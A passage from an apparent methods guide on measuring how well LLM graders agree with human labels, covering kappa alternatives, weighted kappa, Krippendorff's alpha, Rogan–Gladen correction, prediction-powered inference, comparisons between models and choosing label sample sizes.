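Critics of kappa have proposed several replacements. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet uses 4P(1 − P) to estimate how often the raters guess, where P is the average share of items that the two raters put in category 1. This estimate is highest when the labels are evenly split and falls to zero when they are all the same. A guess matches half the time, so chance agreement is 2P(1 − P). On the skewed set, chance agreement is about 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81.

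PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the agreement rate minus one. It avoids the paradoxes because it depends only on the agreement rate. Bangdiwala's B-statistic is the sum of the squared agreement counts for the two categories, divided by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each category. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend it partly because it stays closest to the agreement rate when labels are unbalanced.

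Kappa's defenders can reply that the low value on the skewed set is informative. Of the 20 items that at least one rater put in category 2, the raters agreed on only 5, which is a problem for anyone who cares about that category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports a similar case from real data, in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, but kappa was only 0.18. They agreed on only one of the 8 eyes that either examiner rated "no".

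Vach and Gerke (2023) respond to the proposal to replace kappa with AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They note that both statistics depend on the base rate. At a fixed agreement rate, AC1 rises as the labels become more unbalanced, while kappa falls. They also note that kappa is zero when two raters' labels are unrelated, while AC1 can be positive or negative in that case.

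AC1, PABAK and the B-statistic stay close to the agreement rate, which is no advantage for model graders when that rate is misleading. At a base rate of 5%, the example grader has an AC1 of 0.93, while the grader that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.95. This is because Gwet's estimate of guessing assumes that raters guess less when their labels are more unbalanced, so AC1 treats a grader that always gives the common verdict as one that rarely guesses. PABAK and the B-statistic also score the grader that never flags anything higher, at 0.90 against 0.88 for PABAK and 0.95 against about 0.93 for B.

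A more moderate defence accepts the critics' mathematics but rejects their conclusion. *Why kappa?* (2022) grants that the arguments against kappa are sound but considers them minor compared with the faults of raw agreement. In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter stress how strongly kappa depends on the true base rate, but conclude that under certain conditions it can indicate how much labelling errors weaken a measured association, and so can be informative about validity as well as consistency.

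Much of the dispute comes from using one number to describe two categories. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative items separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items both raters mark positive, divided by the total number of positive labels from both. On the skewed set, this gives 0.91 for category 1 and 0.40 for category 2. For the example grader, the figures are 0.77 for harmful and 0.94 for harmless. When one set of labels is a trusted reference, sensitivity and specificity also describe the two categories separately, and they show whether the grader errs by missing items or by wrongly flagging them.

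### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

Ordinary kappa treats all mismatches alike. That is reasonable for unordered categories, but on a five-point scale giving a 4 instead of a 5 is a smaller mistake than giving a 1. Weighted kappa assigns each mismatch a cost that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

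Suppose people score 100 responses for severity from 1 to 3, and give 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes. Two graders each get 80 responses right and give each score as often as the people do. The first grader's mistakes are all one point off. It scores five of the ones as 2, five of the twos as 1, five other twos as 3, and five of the threes as 2. The second grader scores ten of the ones as 3 and ten of the threes as 1.

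| | Grader with one-point errors | Grader with two-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The agreement rate and ordinary kappa do not distinguish between these graders. Weighted kappa does, but its size depends heavily on the weights, and no general rule determines which weights are right. A reported weighted kappa of 0.83 is therefore incomplete without the weights. Evaluators should also choose the weights before seeing the results, since quadratic weights usually raise the kappa of a grader whose mistakes are small.

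### Krippendorff's alpha for several raters or missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Larger labelling projects rarely look like that, because five people may share the work and each item may get two or three labels. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by working with pairs of labels:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

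Alpha compares the observed disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item with the disagreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all the labels. An item needs at least two labels to contribute. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between labels, so alpha can be used for unordered categories, ranks or numerical scores. With two complete sets of yes-or-no labels, alpha is nearly the same as kappa. For the 200 responses, it is 0.71.

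*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to check whether a model could extract details of human labelling from research papers, such as how the annotators were recruited and trained. Alpha was 0.606 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the adjudicated labels, and 0.585 between human annotators. This comparison favours the model because adjudicated labels are more consistent than one person's labels, although the paper reports that a separate comparison with individual annotators also supported its conclusion. Alpha also depends on what counts as a match. Where an entry could contain several values, the paper counted partial overlap as agreement.

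Alpha treats all raters as interchangeable, so an evaluator shouldn't just add the grader to a group of people and report the overall alpha. With five people and one grader, 10 of the 15 pairs of labels on each item are between people, so the overall alpha could look respectable even if the grader agreed with nobody. An evaluator can avoid this by computing alpha for the people alone and comparing the grader with them separately.

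### Correlation for rankings

Correlation measures whether higher human scores go with higher grader scores. Pearson's correlation, the usual linear version, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Rank versions, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order of the scores.

Neither kind of correlation measures whether the scores themselves match. Suppose people give 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the grader adds one point to every score. The agreement rate is zero, and the grader's average is 3.5 instead of 2.5. Yet both correlations are 1, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, linear correlation depends only on each score's distance from that rater's own average, and adding a constant changes neither. Quadratic weighted kappa drops to 0.71, which would still look fairly good. The simplest safeguard is to also report the average difference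 between grader and human scores.

A constant shift may do no harm if the evaluation only ranks chatbots, because every chatbot's score changes by the same amount. It matters if a chatbot must score at least 3 before release. A shift that differs between chatbots can also make the ranking wrong, as when a grader adds a point only to responses from its own model family.

Correlation also depends on which items the evaluator includes. The same grader tends to have a higher correlation on a mix of terrible and excellent responses than on a set where all the responses are fairly good. An evaluator who wants to rank ten chatbots should correlate their ten average scores rather than the scores of individual responses. Averaging removes much of the noise in single scores, so a grader may rank chatbots well and still be unreliable about any one response.

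### Verbal scales and fixed thresholds

Reports often describe kappa in words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, zero or less is "poor" agreement, above zero and up to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

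The words can mean little. The example grader's agreement with people is "fair" at a base rate of 1%, "moderate" at 5% and "substantial" at 20%, although its sensitivity and specificity never change. Switching to another statistic can also change the label. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

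Vach and Gerke advise against using the scale for AC1 at all, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, but researchers still use it. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checked patients' reports to a Norwegian register of tonsil surgery, used the same verbal labels for both statistics and relied on AC1 where they differed.

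Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues use 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement, citing a 2012 article by McHugh, and mention that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. The example grader's 0.71 would meet the first standard but not the second. Neither standard depends on how well humans agree with each other on the task.

A threshold also can't show whether a grader's mistakes matter for the decision at hand. Missing a quarter of harmful responses may be acceptable when a team wants to know which of two very different chatbots is safer, but probably not when the grader is the only check before a dangerous reply reaches a user. A team can set a better threshold by starting from its decision, for example by asking what share of harmful responses it can accept missing.

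### UK AISI's regression framework

All the statistics so far reduce disagreement to one or two numbers without showing its cause. A low alpha could mean that the grader's scores are noisy, or that the grader is consistently stricter than people. A team can correct a consistent shift much more easily than noise.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present UK AISI's alternative, which is to fit a regression model to the individual scores. The model treats each score as the result of several influences and estimates them together. For scores from 1 to 10, given by a person and a grader to the answers of chatbots A and B, it can be as simple as

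φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × chatbot

Here "grader" is +1 for the model grader and −1 for the person, and "chatbot" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The result, φ, is a position on a continuous scale, which estimated cutpoints divide into the ten possible scores. On this scale, the difference between the model grader and the person is 2β₁, and that between the chatbots is 2β₂. The framework is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each difference.

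Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data in which each chatbot answers 50 questions once. The model shows that the grader is stricter than the person and that chatbot A is better than B. The same analysis thus checks the grader and produces the evaluation's result.

In the statistical model, a term for each combination of grader and chatbot can show whether graders favour their own model family. A term for response length tests for a preference for long answers, and terms for each combination of grader and item show whether disagreement is concentrated on certain questions. With several people and several graders, a hierarchical version of the model estimates an average for each group and how far each member departs from it.

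The framework can also explain why a conventional statistic is low. In another simulation, Krippendorff's alpha between people and graders was below zero, mostly because the graders were stricter. The regression showed that people consistently gave higher scores and that the graders had no particular trouble with individual questions. When Dubois and colleagues removed each rater's average shift, alpha rose substantially. Although the negative alpha looks like complete failure, a team in that position could adjust the grader's prompt or allow for the shift when reading the scores.

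All the paper's data are simulated, so it shows that the method can separate these causes when the statistical model fits the data, but not how often real graders are merely too strict. The method also requires more statistical skill than kappa, and its estimates are in units that don't correspond directly to points on the scoring scale.

An evaluator can also miss a serious problem by leaving an important term out of the regression. In the 200-response example, people flag 20% of responses and the grader flags 19%, because its 10 misses and 8 wrong flags almost cancel out. A regression with only a grader term would estimate a difference of about −0.06 on the log-odds scale. Dubois and colleagues mention −0.18 to 0.18 as a common range for differences too small to matter. With enough responses to make the estimate precise, this grader would count as practically equivalent to people, even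 though it misses a quarter of the harmful responses. The evaluator could detect these misses by predicting the grader's verdict from the human label, so that the model estimates sensitivity and specificity.

### Choosing a statistic

The table below lists statistics suited to common kinds of grader output. The agreement rate is usually enough for pairwise choices, where the grader picks the better of two responses. Collot and colleagues note that such comparisons naturally produce balanced labels, so a grader gains little by always giving the same verdict.

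| Grader output | Purpose | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Measure how often a behaviour occurs, or compare systems | Sensitivity and specificity, with J or balanced accuracy if one figure is needed to choose a grader |
| Yes or no | Find individual harmful responses | Sensitivity, and the share of flagged responses that people also call harmful |
| Yes or no | Compare the grader with human–human agreement | Kappa and agreement rate, on the same items for both comparisons |
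| Unordered categories | See which categories the grader confuses | Full table of counts, with the share correct in each category |
| Ordered scores | Use the score of each response | Weighted kappa with its weights named, and the average difference from human scores |
| Any labels from several people, some missing | Measure how consistent the human labels are | Krippendorff's alpha, with its distance measure named |
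| Ordered or numerical scores | Rank systems | Rank correlation of the systems' average scores, and the grader's average shift for each system |
| Choice between two responses | Learn which response people prefer | Agreement rate, with the order of the responses randomised |
| Any of these | Find out why the grader and people disagree | Regression with terms for grader, system, item and suspected biases |

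## What agreement says about the reported score

The agreement rate gives only the maximum distance between the reported score and the score people would have given. Suppose people pass 100 of 200 answers, and three graders each agree with them on 180. The first grader is lenient and all 20 of its mistakes are false passes, so it passes 120 answers and reports 60%. The second is strict and makes 20 false fails, so it reports 40%. The third makes ten mistakes of each kind and reports 50%, which matches the human score. All three have an agreement rate of 90% and a kappa of 0.80.

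The error in the score depends on the number of false passes minus the number of false fails, while the agreement rate depends on their sum. A grader with 90% agreement can therefore be off by at most 10 points in either direction on the labelled items. This limit doesn't hold for other items. For example, a lenient grader that passes every correct answer and 20% of failing ones would report a 28% pass rate on a set where only 10% truly pass.

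### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Sensitivity and specificity do determine the size and direction of the error. A grader flags some of the truly positive items and, by mistake, some of the negative ones. If b is the base rate, the expected raw score p is

p = b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)

For the 200 chatbot responses in the running example, this gives 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.19, which matches the 38 responses that the grader flagged. Solving for b turns the raw score into a corrected one:

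b = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the grader would raise if nothing were harmful. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage an imperfect grader causes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

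On the 200 responses, the corrected score is 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%. This has to match the human figure because the error rates came from the same responses. The correction is useful for outputs that nobody has labelled. If the same grader flags 8.5% of a new set, the corrected score is 0.035 / 0.70 = 5%.

The raw score was one point too low on the labelled set and 3.5 points too high on the new one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where the error changes direction:

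expected raw score − b = (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × (t − b)

where t = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

Raw scores are too high when the true rate is below t and too low when it is above. For the example grader, t is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%. Lee and colleagues illustrate the formula with a grader that correctly passes 90% of good answers and correctly fails 70% of bad ones. Its t is 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates the accuracy of any model above that.

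The correction requires J to be above zero, and it can produce impossible values. For instance, a raw score of 3% from the example grader becomes −2.9%. An evaluator would report zero, but a clearly negative value also suggests that the grader raises fewer false alarms on the new set than on the labelled one.

The same correction extends to more than two categories, using a table of how often the grader mistakes each true category for each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews on a six-point scale with a grader that avoided extreme verdicts. The grader gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the estimate to about 265. The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of categories, so rare categories may not have enough labels.

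### How uncertain a corrected score is

A corrected score has two sources of uncertainty. The graded outputs are only a sample, and so are the labelled items that supply the error rates. Let n be the number of graded outputs, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of labelled items that people called positive and negative. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + b² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

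Suppose the new set contains 2,000 responses. The usual 95% interval around the raw score runs from 7.3% to 9.7%, which excludes the true 5%. The interval from the variance formula extends 5 points on either side of the corrected score, from about 0% to 10%. Grading an unlimited number of further responses would narrow it only to 4.7 points on either side, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 160 harmless responses used to estimate specificity.

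Lee and colleagues build their interval from this variance, adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count to make it work better in small samples. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 graded outputs, 200 labels and their 90%/70% grader. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy where the raw score goes from too high to too low.

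They also estimate that a team needs about 200 labels to get an interval less than 0.1 wide. This assumes the same grader, a raw score of 30%, an unlimited number of graded outputs, and labels split equally between correct and incorrect answers. But their published formula gives a width of about 0.13 at 200 labels, and a team would need roughly 360 to get below 0.1. The case is also unusually favourable. A grader that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers would report 30% if no answer were correct, so the corrected score is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. At a raw score of 50%, a team would need close to 900 labels for the same width under the formula.

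Dividing the labels unequally can help. If r is the false-pass rate divided by the false-fail rate, the interval is shortest when

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √r × m₁

At a raw score of 50%, the 90%/70% grader has r = 3, so about 127 of 200 labels should go to incorrect answers and 73 to correct ones. Lee and colleagues first label about ten answers of each kind to estimate r. The rule is an approximation for graders with high sensitivity and specificity. A team can only aim for this split, because it doesn't know whether an answer is correct until someone has labelled it.

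### When counting human labels works better

A team that can collect 200 human labels could skip the grader, label 200 randomly chosen outputs, and count the positives. In the example, this would estimate the 5% rate to within 3 points, compared with 5 points for the corrected grader.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader does better, assuming an unlimited supply of graded outputs and many labels. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for it to do better at all. If both are 90%, it does better for true rates between 17% and 83%, and the gain is largest near 50%.

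They then tested a real grader, GPT-4.1-mini, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. They treated the users' votes as the truth and estimated how often each of six models wins. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the labelled pairs to estimate the grader's error rates and the rest as the test set. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, though, from 0.178 for Vicuna to 0.267 for LLaMA, so a win rate of 50% would have a margin of roughly 9 to 13 points on either side.

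Lee and colleagues plotted the sensitivity and specificity of seven graders on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark of instruction following, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The Chatbot Arena result may understate the graders' accuracy somewhat, because a single user's vote is a noisy reference.

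For many tasks, then, the correction has no advantage over having people label the same number of the evaluated outputs directly. It saves money mainly when a team has already paid for labels and wants to reuse them to correct scores on new outputs.

### Whether error rates carry over to new outputs

Reuse is safe only if sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new outputs. Lee and colleagues argue that this is a milder assumption than other corrections make, because it allows the base rate to change. The table shows several methods applied to the example's new set, where 5% of responses are harmful. All of them use the labelled set, where 20% were harmful.

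| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Nothing, but the grader must make no net error | 8.5% |
| Human rate from the labelled set | The base rate | 20% |
| Raw score plus the old gap between human and grader rates | That gap | 9.5% |
| Share truly harmful among flagged and unflagged responses | Both shares | 12.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 5.0% |

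The Rogan–Gladen correction is exact in this example because the example holds the grader's error rates fixed, but those rates may well change along with the base rate. Among replies to provocative prompts, the harmless ones include refusals that mention a dangerous subject, and a grader could easily flag some of them. Ordinary traffic includes many recipes and emails that no grader would flag. Suppose specificity rises from 95% to 99% on such traffic. The grader then flags 4.7% of responses, which is close to the true rate, but the correction still subtracts five points for expected false alarms and gives zero. If specificity falls to 90% instead, the raw score is 13.3% and the corrected score is 11.8%.

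Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could change a grader's error rates in this way. A team can estimate separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correct each group's score, and then average the corrected scores, weighted by each group's share of the new set. This requires human labels in every group and only corrects for differences the team has thought of.

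### Prediction-powered inference

Adding the old gap to the new raw score gave 9.5% because the labels came from a different set of responses. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, does the same sum with labels from the set under evaluation. The evaluator

1. runs the grader on all the outputs,
2. draws a random sample of them for people to label,
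3. subtracts the grader's average from the human average on that sample, and
4. adds the difference to the grader's average on all the outputs.

Suppose the grader flags 8.5% of the 2,000 new responses. People label a random 200 of them and find 11 harmful, or 5.5%. The grader flagged 19 of the same 200, or 9.5%. The estimated harmful share of all 2,000 is 8.5 + (5.5 − 9.5) = 4.5%. The grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole set, so the sample probably contained slightly more harm. The method lowers the human figure to correct for this.

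This method doesn't use sensitivity or specificity and makes no assumption about what kind of errors the grader makes. It also works for numerical scores. With a poor grader, however, the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives it a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (grader average on all outputs − grader average on the sample)

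At λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The software sets λ to minimize the variance. For the example grader the best value is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 5.1% with a margin of about 2.6 points, compared with 3 points for the human labels alone.

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) applied PPI++ to product search, where the score was the share of the top four results that were relevant. Thirty human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give. Nearly all of this gain came from the first 3,000 graded queries, so beyond that point only more human labels would reduce the error much further. Divekar cautions that the labelled queries must come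 from the same distribution as the rest.

Prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels for every new set, while Rogan–Gladen can reuse old ones but must assume that error rates stay constant. Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a team can't reuse old labels and also avoid that assumption. If PPI++ uses labels from another set, its estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J, which makes the formula the same as Rogan–Gladen. In the example, 20% + (8.5% − 19%) / 0.70 is again 5%. If J were 0.1, λ would be 10, and any error in the borrowed figures would grow tenfold.

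### How many human labels a grader saves

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measures the saving as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader. The study accompanies evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests. The effective sample size is

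human labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all graded items)]

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. In simulations with 1,000 graded items, a ρ² of 0.4 made the labels worth about 1.5 times their number and a ρ² of 0.6 about 2.3 times. At 0.2, the least favourable case gained only 6%. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises against using a grader below 0.2.

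These savings are modest for small studies. With 30 human labels and 300 graded items, a ρ² of 0.4 is worth about 17 extra labels. The savings also depend on the base rate. The example grader has a ρ² of 0.51 when 20% of responses are harmful, so 200 labels out of 2,000 responses would be worth about 370. When only 5% are harmful, its ρ² is 0.30 and the same 200 labels would be worth about 274.

The guarantees hold only if the evaluator chooses the items to label at random and develops the grader's prompt on other data. If someone adjusts the prompt after looking at mismatches in the labelled sample, the grader will seem more accurate on that sample than on other items, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared, and evalstats reports no corrected results below 15.

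The study also claims that high agreement doesn't make it safe to run statistical tests on raw grader scores. In its simulations, a biased grader scored two groups with the same true average, so a test at the usual 5% level should have reported a difference 5% of the time. On five-point scores, false findings were most common when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a grader with little random noise can agree closely with people and still be slightly biased towards one group, and with many scores even a slight bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a strongly biased grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

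Arawjo shows the same problem in 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics chosen because trained raters had scored them almost equally. The raters' scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Six models graded the essays, and their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores on 30 essays per topic. A test on the raw averages found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. The corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, it found one 5% of the time, which is the expected false-positive rate. The case shows that a test can give a false result even when kappa is respectable, but it doesn't show how often this happens in published work.

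### Comparing two models

The essay topics differed because the grader was more generous to some than to others. The same can happen when an evaluation compares AI systems. Suppose models A and B both answer 50% of questions correctly, and the grader correctly passes 90% of good answers from each. It correctly fails 90% of A's bad answers but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The raw scores are

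A: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50%

B: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55%

B appears five points better than A, although the two are equally good. If B's true accuracy were 46%, it would score 52% and still rank above A. Grading more answers only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. When error rates are the same for both models, the raw gap shrinks but keeps its direction, as the earlier discussion of J explained.

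Correcting both scores with the same error rates doesn't solve the problem. If the team has labels only for A's answers, it will divide both scores by A's J of 0.80. A's corrected score is 50%, but B's is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 56%, so the false gap has grown from 5 to 6.25 points. Fiedler gives the general formula for the error in a model's corrected score when the error rates come from another model:

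[ b × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − b) × (difference in specificity) ] / J of the other model

Each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies a mismatch.

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison of two models. The evaluator first calculates J for each model to see whether the grader is good enough, then calculates ΔJ, the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both models. The interval must include zero for shared rates to be acceptable, but this doesn't prove that sharing them is safe.

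In one set of simulations, the models' true accuracies differed by five points and J was 0.3 for the first model. As ΔJ rose to 0.3, the shared correction became less accurate than the raw scores. PPI++, with labels from each model, stayed stable.

The real test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Graders read each model's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so no human judgement was involved. A third of the questions were used to estimate the graders' errors, and the rest to compare the models. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. "Shared" means Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates applied to both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the models.

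| Subject and grader | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True gap | Raw | Shared | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
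| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but both the raw scores and the shared correction put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. The grader, Mistral Large, had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using separate Rogan–Gladen error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the gap. All these figures come from one random split of the questions, which may explain part of the exaggeration.

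In law, the gap between the two models' raw scores was almost exactly right, although Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points. The match was luck, because with J below 0.2, the measured gap would have been less than half a point if Mistral Large had made errors at the same rates on both models.

The low values of J may partly reflect the design. Graders were told to pass only reasoning that was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key gives only the final letter, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning. The study covers two small models and a few subjects, so it doesn't show how often comparisons go wrong, but it does show that sharing error rates can reverse a result. PPI++ needed no extra labels and came closer to the true gap than the shared correction did in every row of the table.

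ΔJ can also miss a serious mismatch, because it adds the differences in sensitivity and specificity, and opposite differences can cancel. Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on A's answers, but 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on B's. J is 0.70 for both models and ΔJ is zero, yet if both truly get 50% of answers right, A scores 55% and B scores 45%. Similarly, in engineering, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, with an interval from 7 to 25 points. Evaluators should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately between models.

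Fiedler ends with a checklist for reports of model-graded results:

1. Name the quantity the score is meant to estimate, and the correction, if any.
2. Treat a single model's score and a comparison between models as separate tasks.
3. State how many labels the correction used and whether the models shared them, and justify any sharing.
4. Give confidence intervals, say which sources of chance they cover, and keep the models' answers to the same question paired when calculating them.
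5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, report ΔJ with its interval.
7. If J is low or ΔJ is large, make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.

In the biology comparison, the last item would probably have meant declaring no winner.

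## Choosing the labelled items and how many are needed

A grader that matches people on 10 of 11 items has the same 91% agreement rate as one that matches them on 182 of 200. The true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 98% for the first grader, and from 86% to 94% for the second. An agreement rate therefore means little without its sample size. The rate also depends on how the evaluator picked the items.

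### Intervals for agreement and sensitivity

The ranges above are 95% Wilson intervals. If p is the observed share, n the number of items it rests on and z = 1.96, the interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This confidence interval never extends past 100%, unlike the one from the simpler plus-or-minus formula, and it works reasonably well with few items. In the 200-response example, each figure has its own sample size (n).

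| Figure | Items it rests on | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 200 responses | 91% | 86% to 94% |
| Specificity | 160 harmless responses | 95% | 90% to 97% |
| Sensitivity | 40 harmful responses | 75% | 60% to 86% |

Sensitivity is the least certain of the three because it is estimated from only 40 responses. Kappa is also uncertain, since its usual large-sample interval runs from 0.59 to 0.84, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect" on the verbal scale.

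To plan a set of labels, an evaluator can turn the simpler formula around. For a margin of d on either side of an expected rate p, the number of items is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / d²

The table applies this to the example grader. The last two columns show how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label to find enough harmful ones.

| Margin | Items for agreement near 91% | Harmful items for sensitivity near 75% | Random sample if 20% are harmful | Random sample if 5% are harmful |
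|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 32 | 72 | 360 | 1,440 |
| ±5 points | 126 | 288 | 1,440 | 5,760 |
| ±3 points | 350 | 800 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

The rarer class determines how many labels a team needs. A team could measure agreement to within 5 percentage points with 126 labels, but at a base rate of 5% only about six of those items would be harmful. Even if a grader catches all ten harmful responses in a set, the interval for its sensitivity still reaches down to 72%. The figure of about 200 labels from Lee and colleagues is based on the width of the interval around a corrected score, so it can't be used to decide how many labels a team needs to measure sensitivity.

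Small sets also make it hard to tell whether a change has improved a grader. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) used 49 cases to test graders that check AI systems for regulatory compliance. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised agreement for three of four graders, by 5 to 12 points. The paper estimates that the true margin of error at the case level is about 30 points in either direction, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

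When two graders score the same items, only the items they score differently help show which is better. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a study of a system that turns questions into database queries, Qwen and Claude Opus differed on 13 of 234 items, and those split six to seven. The paper sensibly doesn't claim that the two are equally good.

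### Random samples, categories and verdicts

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The evaluator can calculate agreement, sensitivity and specificity directly from the table of counts and use them as estimates for all the outputs. The drawback is that the sample will usually contain few items of any rare type.

Sampling by category sets a quota for each kind of output so that no important group is missing. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, spread 320 human-labelled responses across models, types of challenge, tasks and subject areas. If the quotas differ from the groups' real shares, the evaluator has to weight each group's results by its real share. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 95% of replies to ordinary prompts and 85% of replies to provocative ones, and provocative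 prompts make up a tenth of traffic. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 90% agreement, while the weighted figure is 94%.

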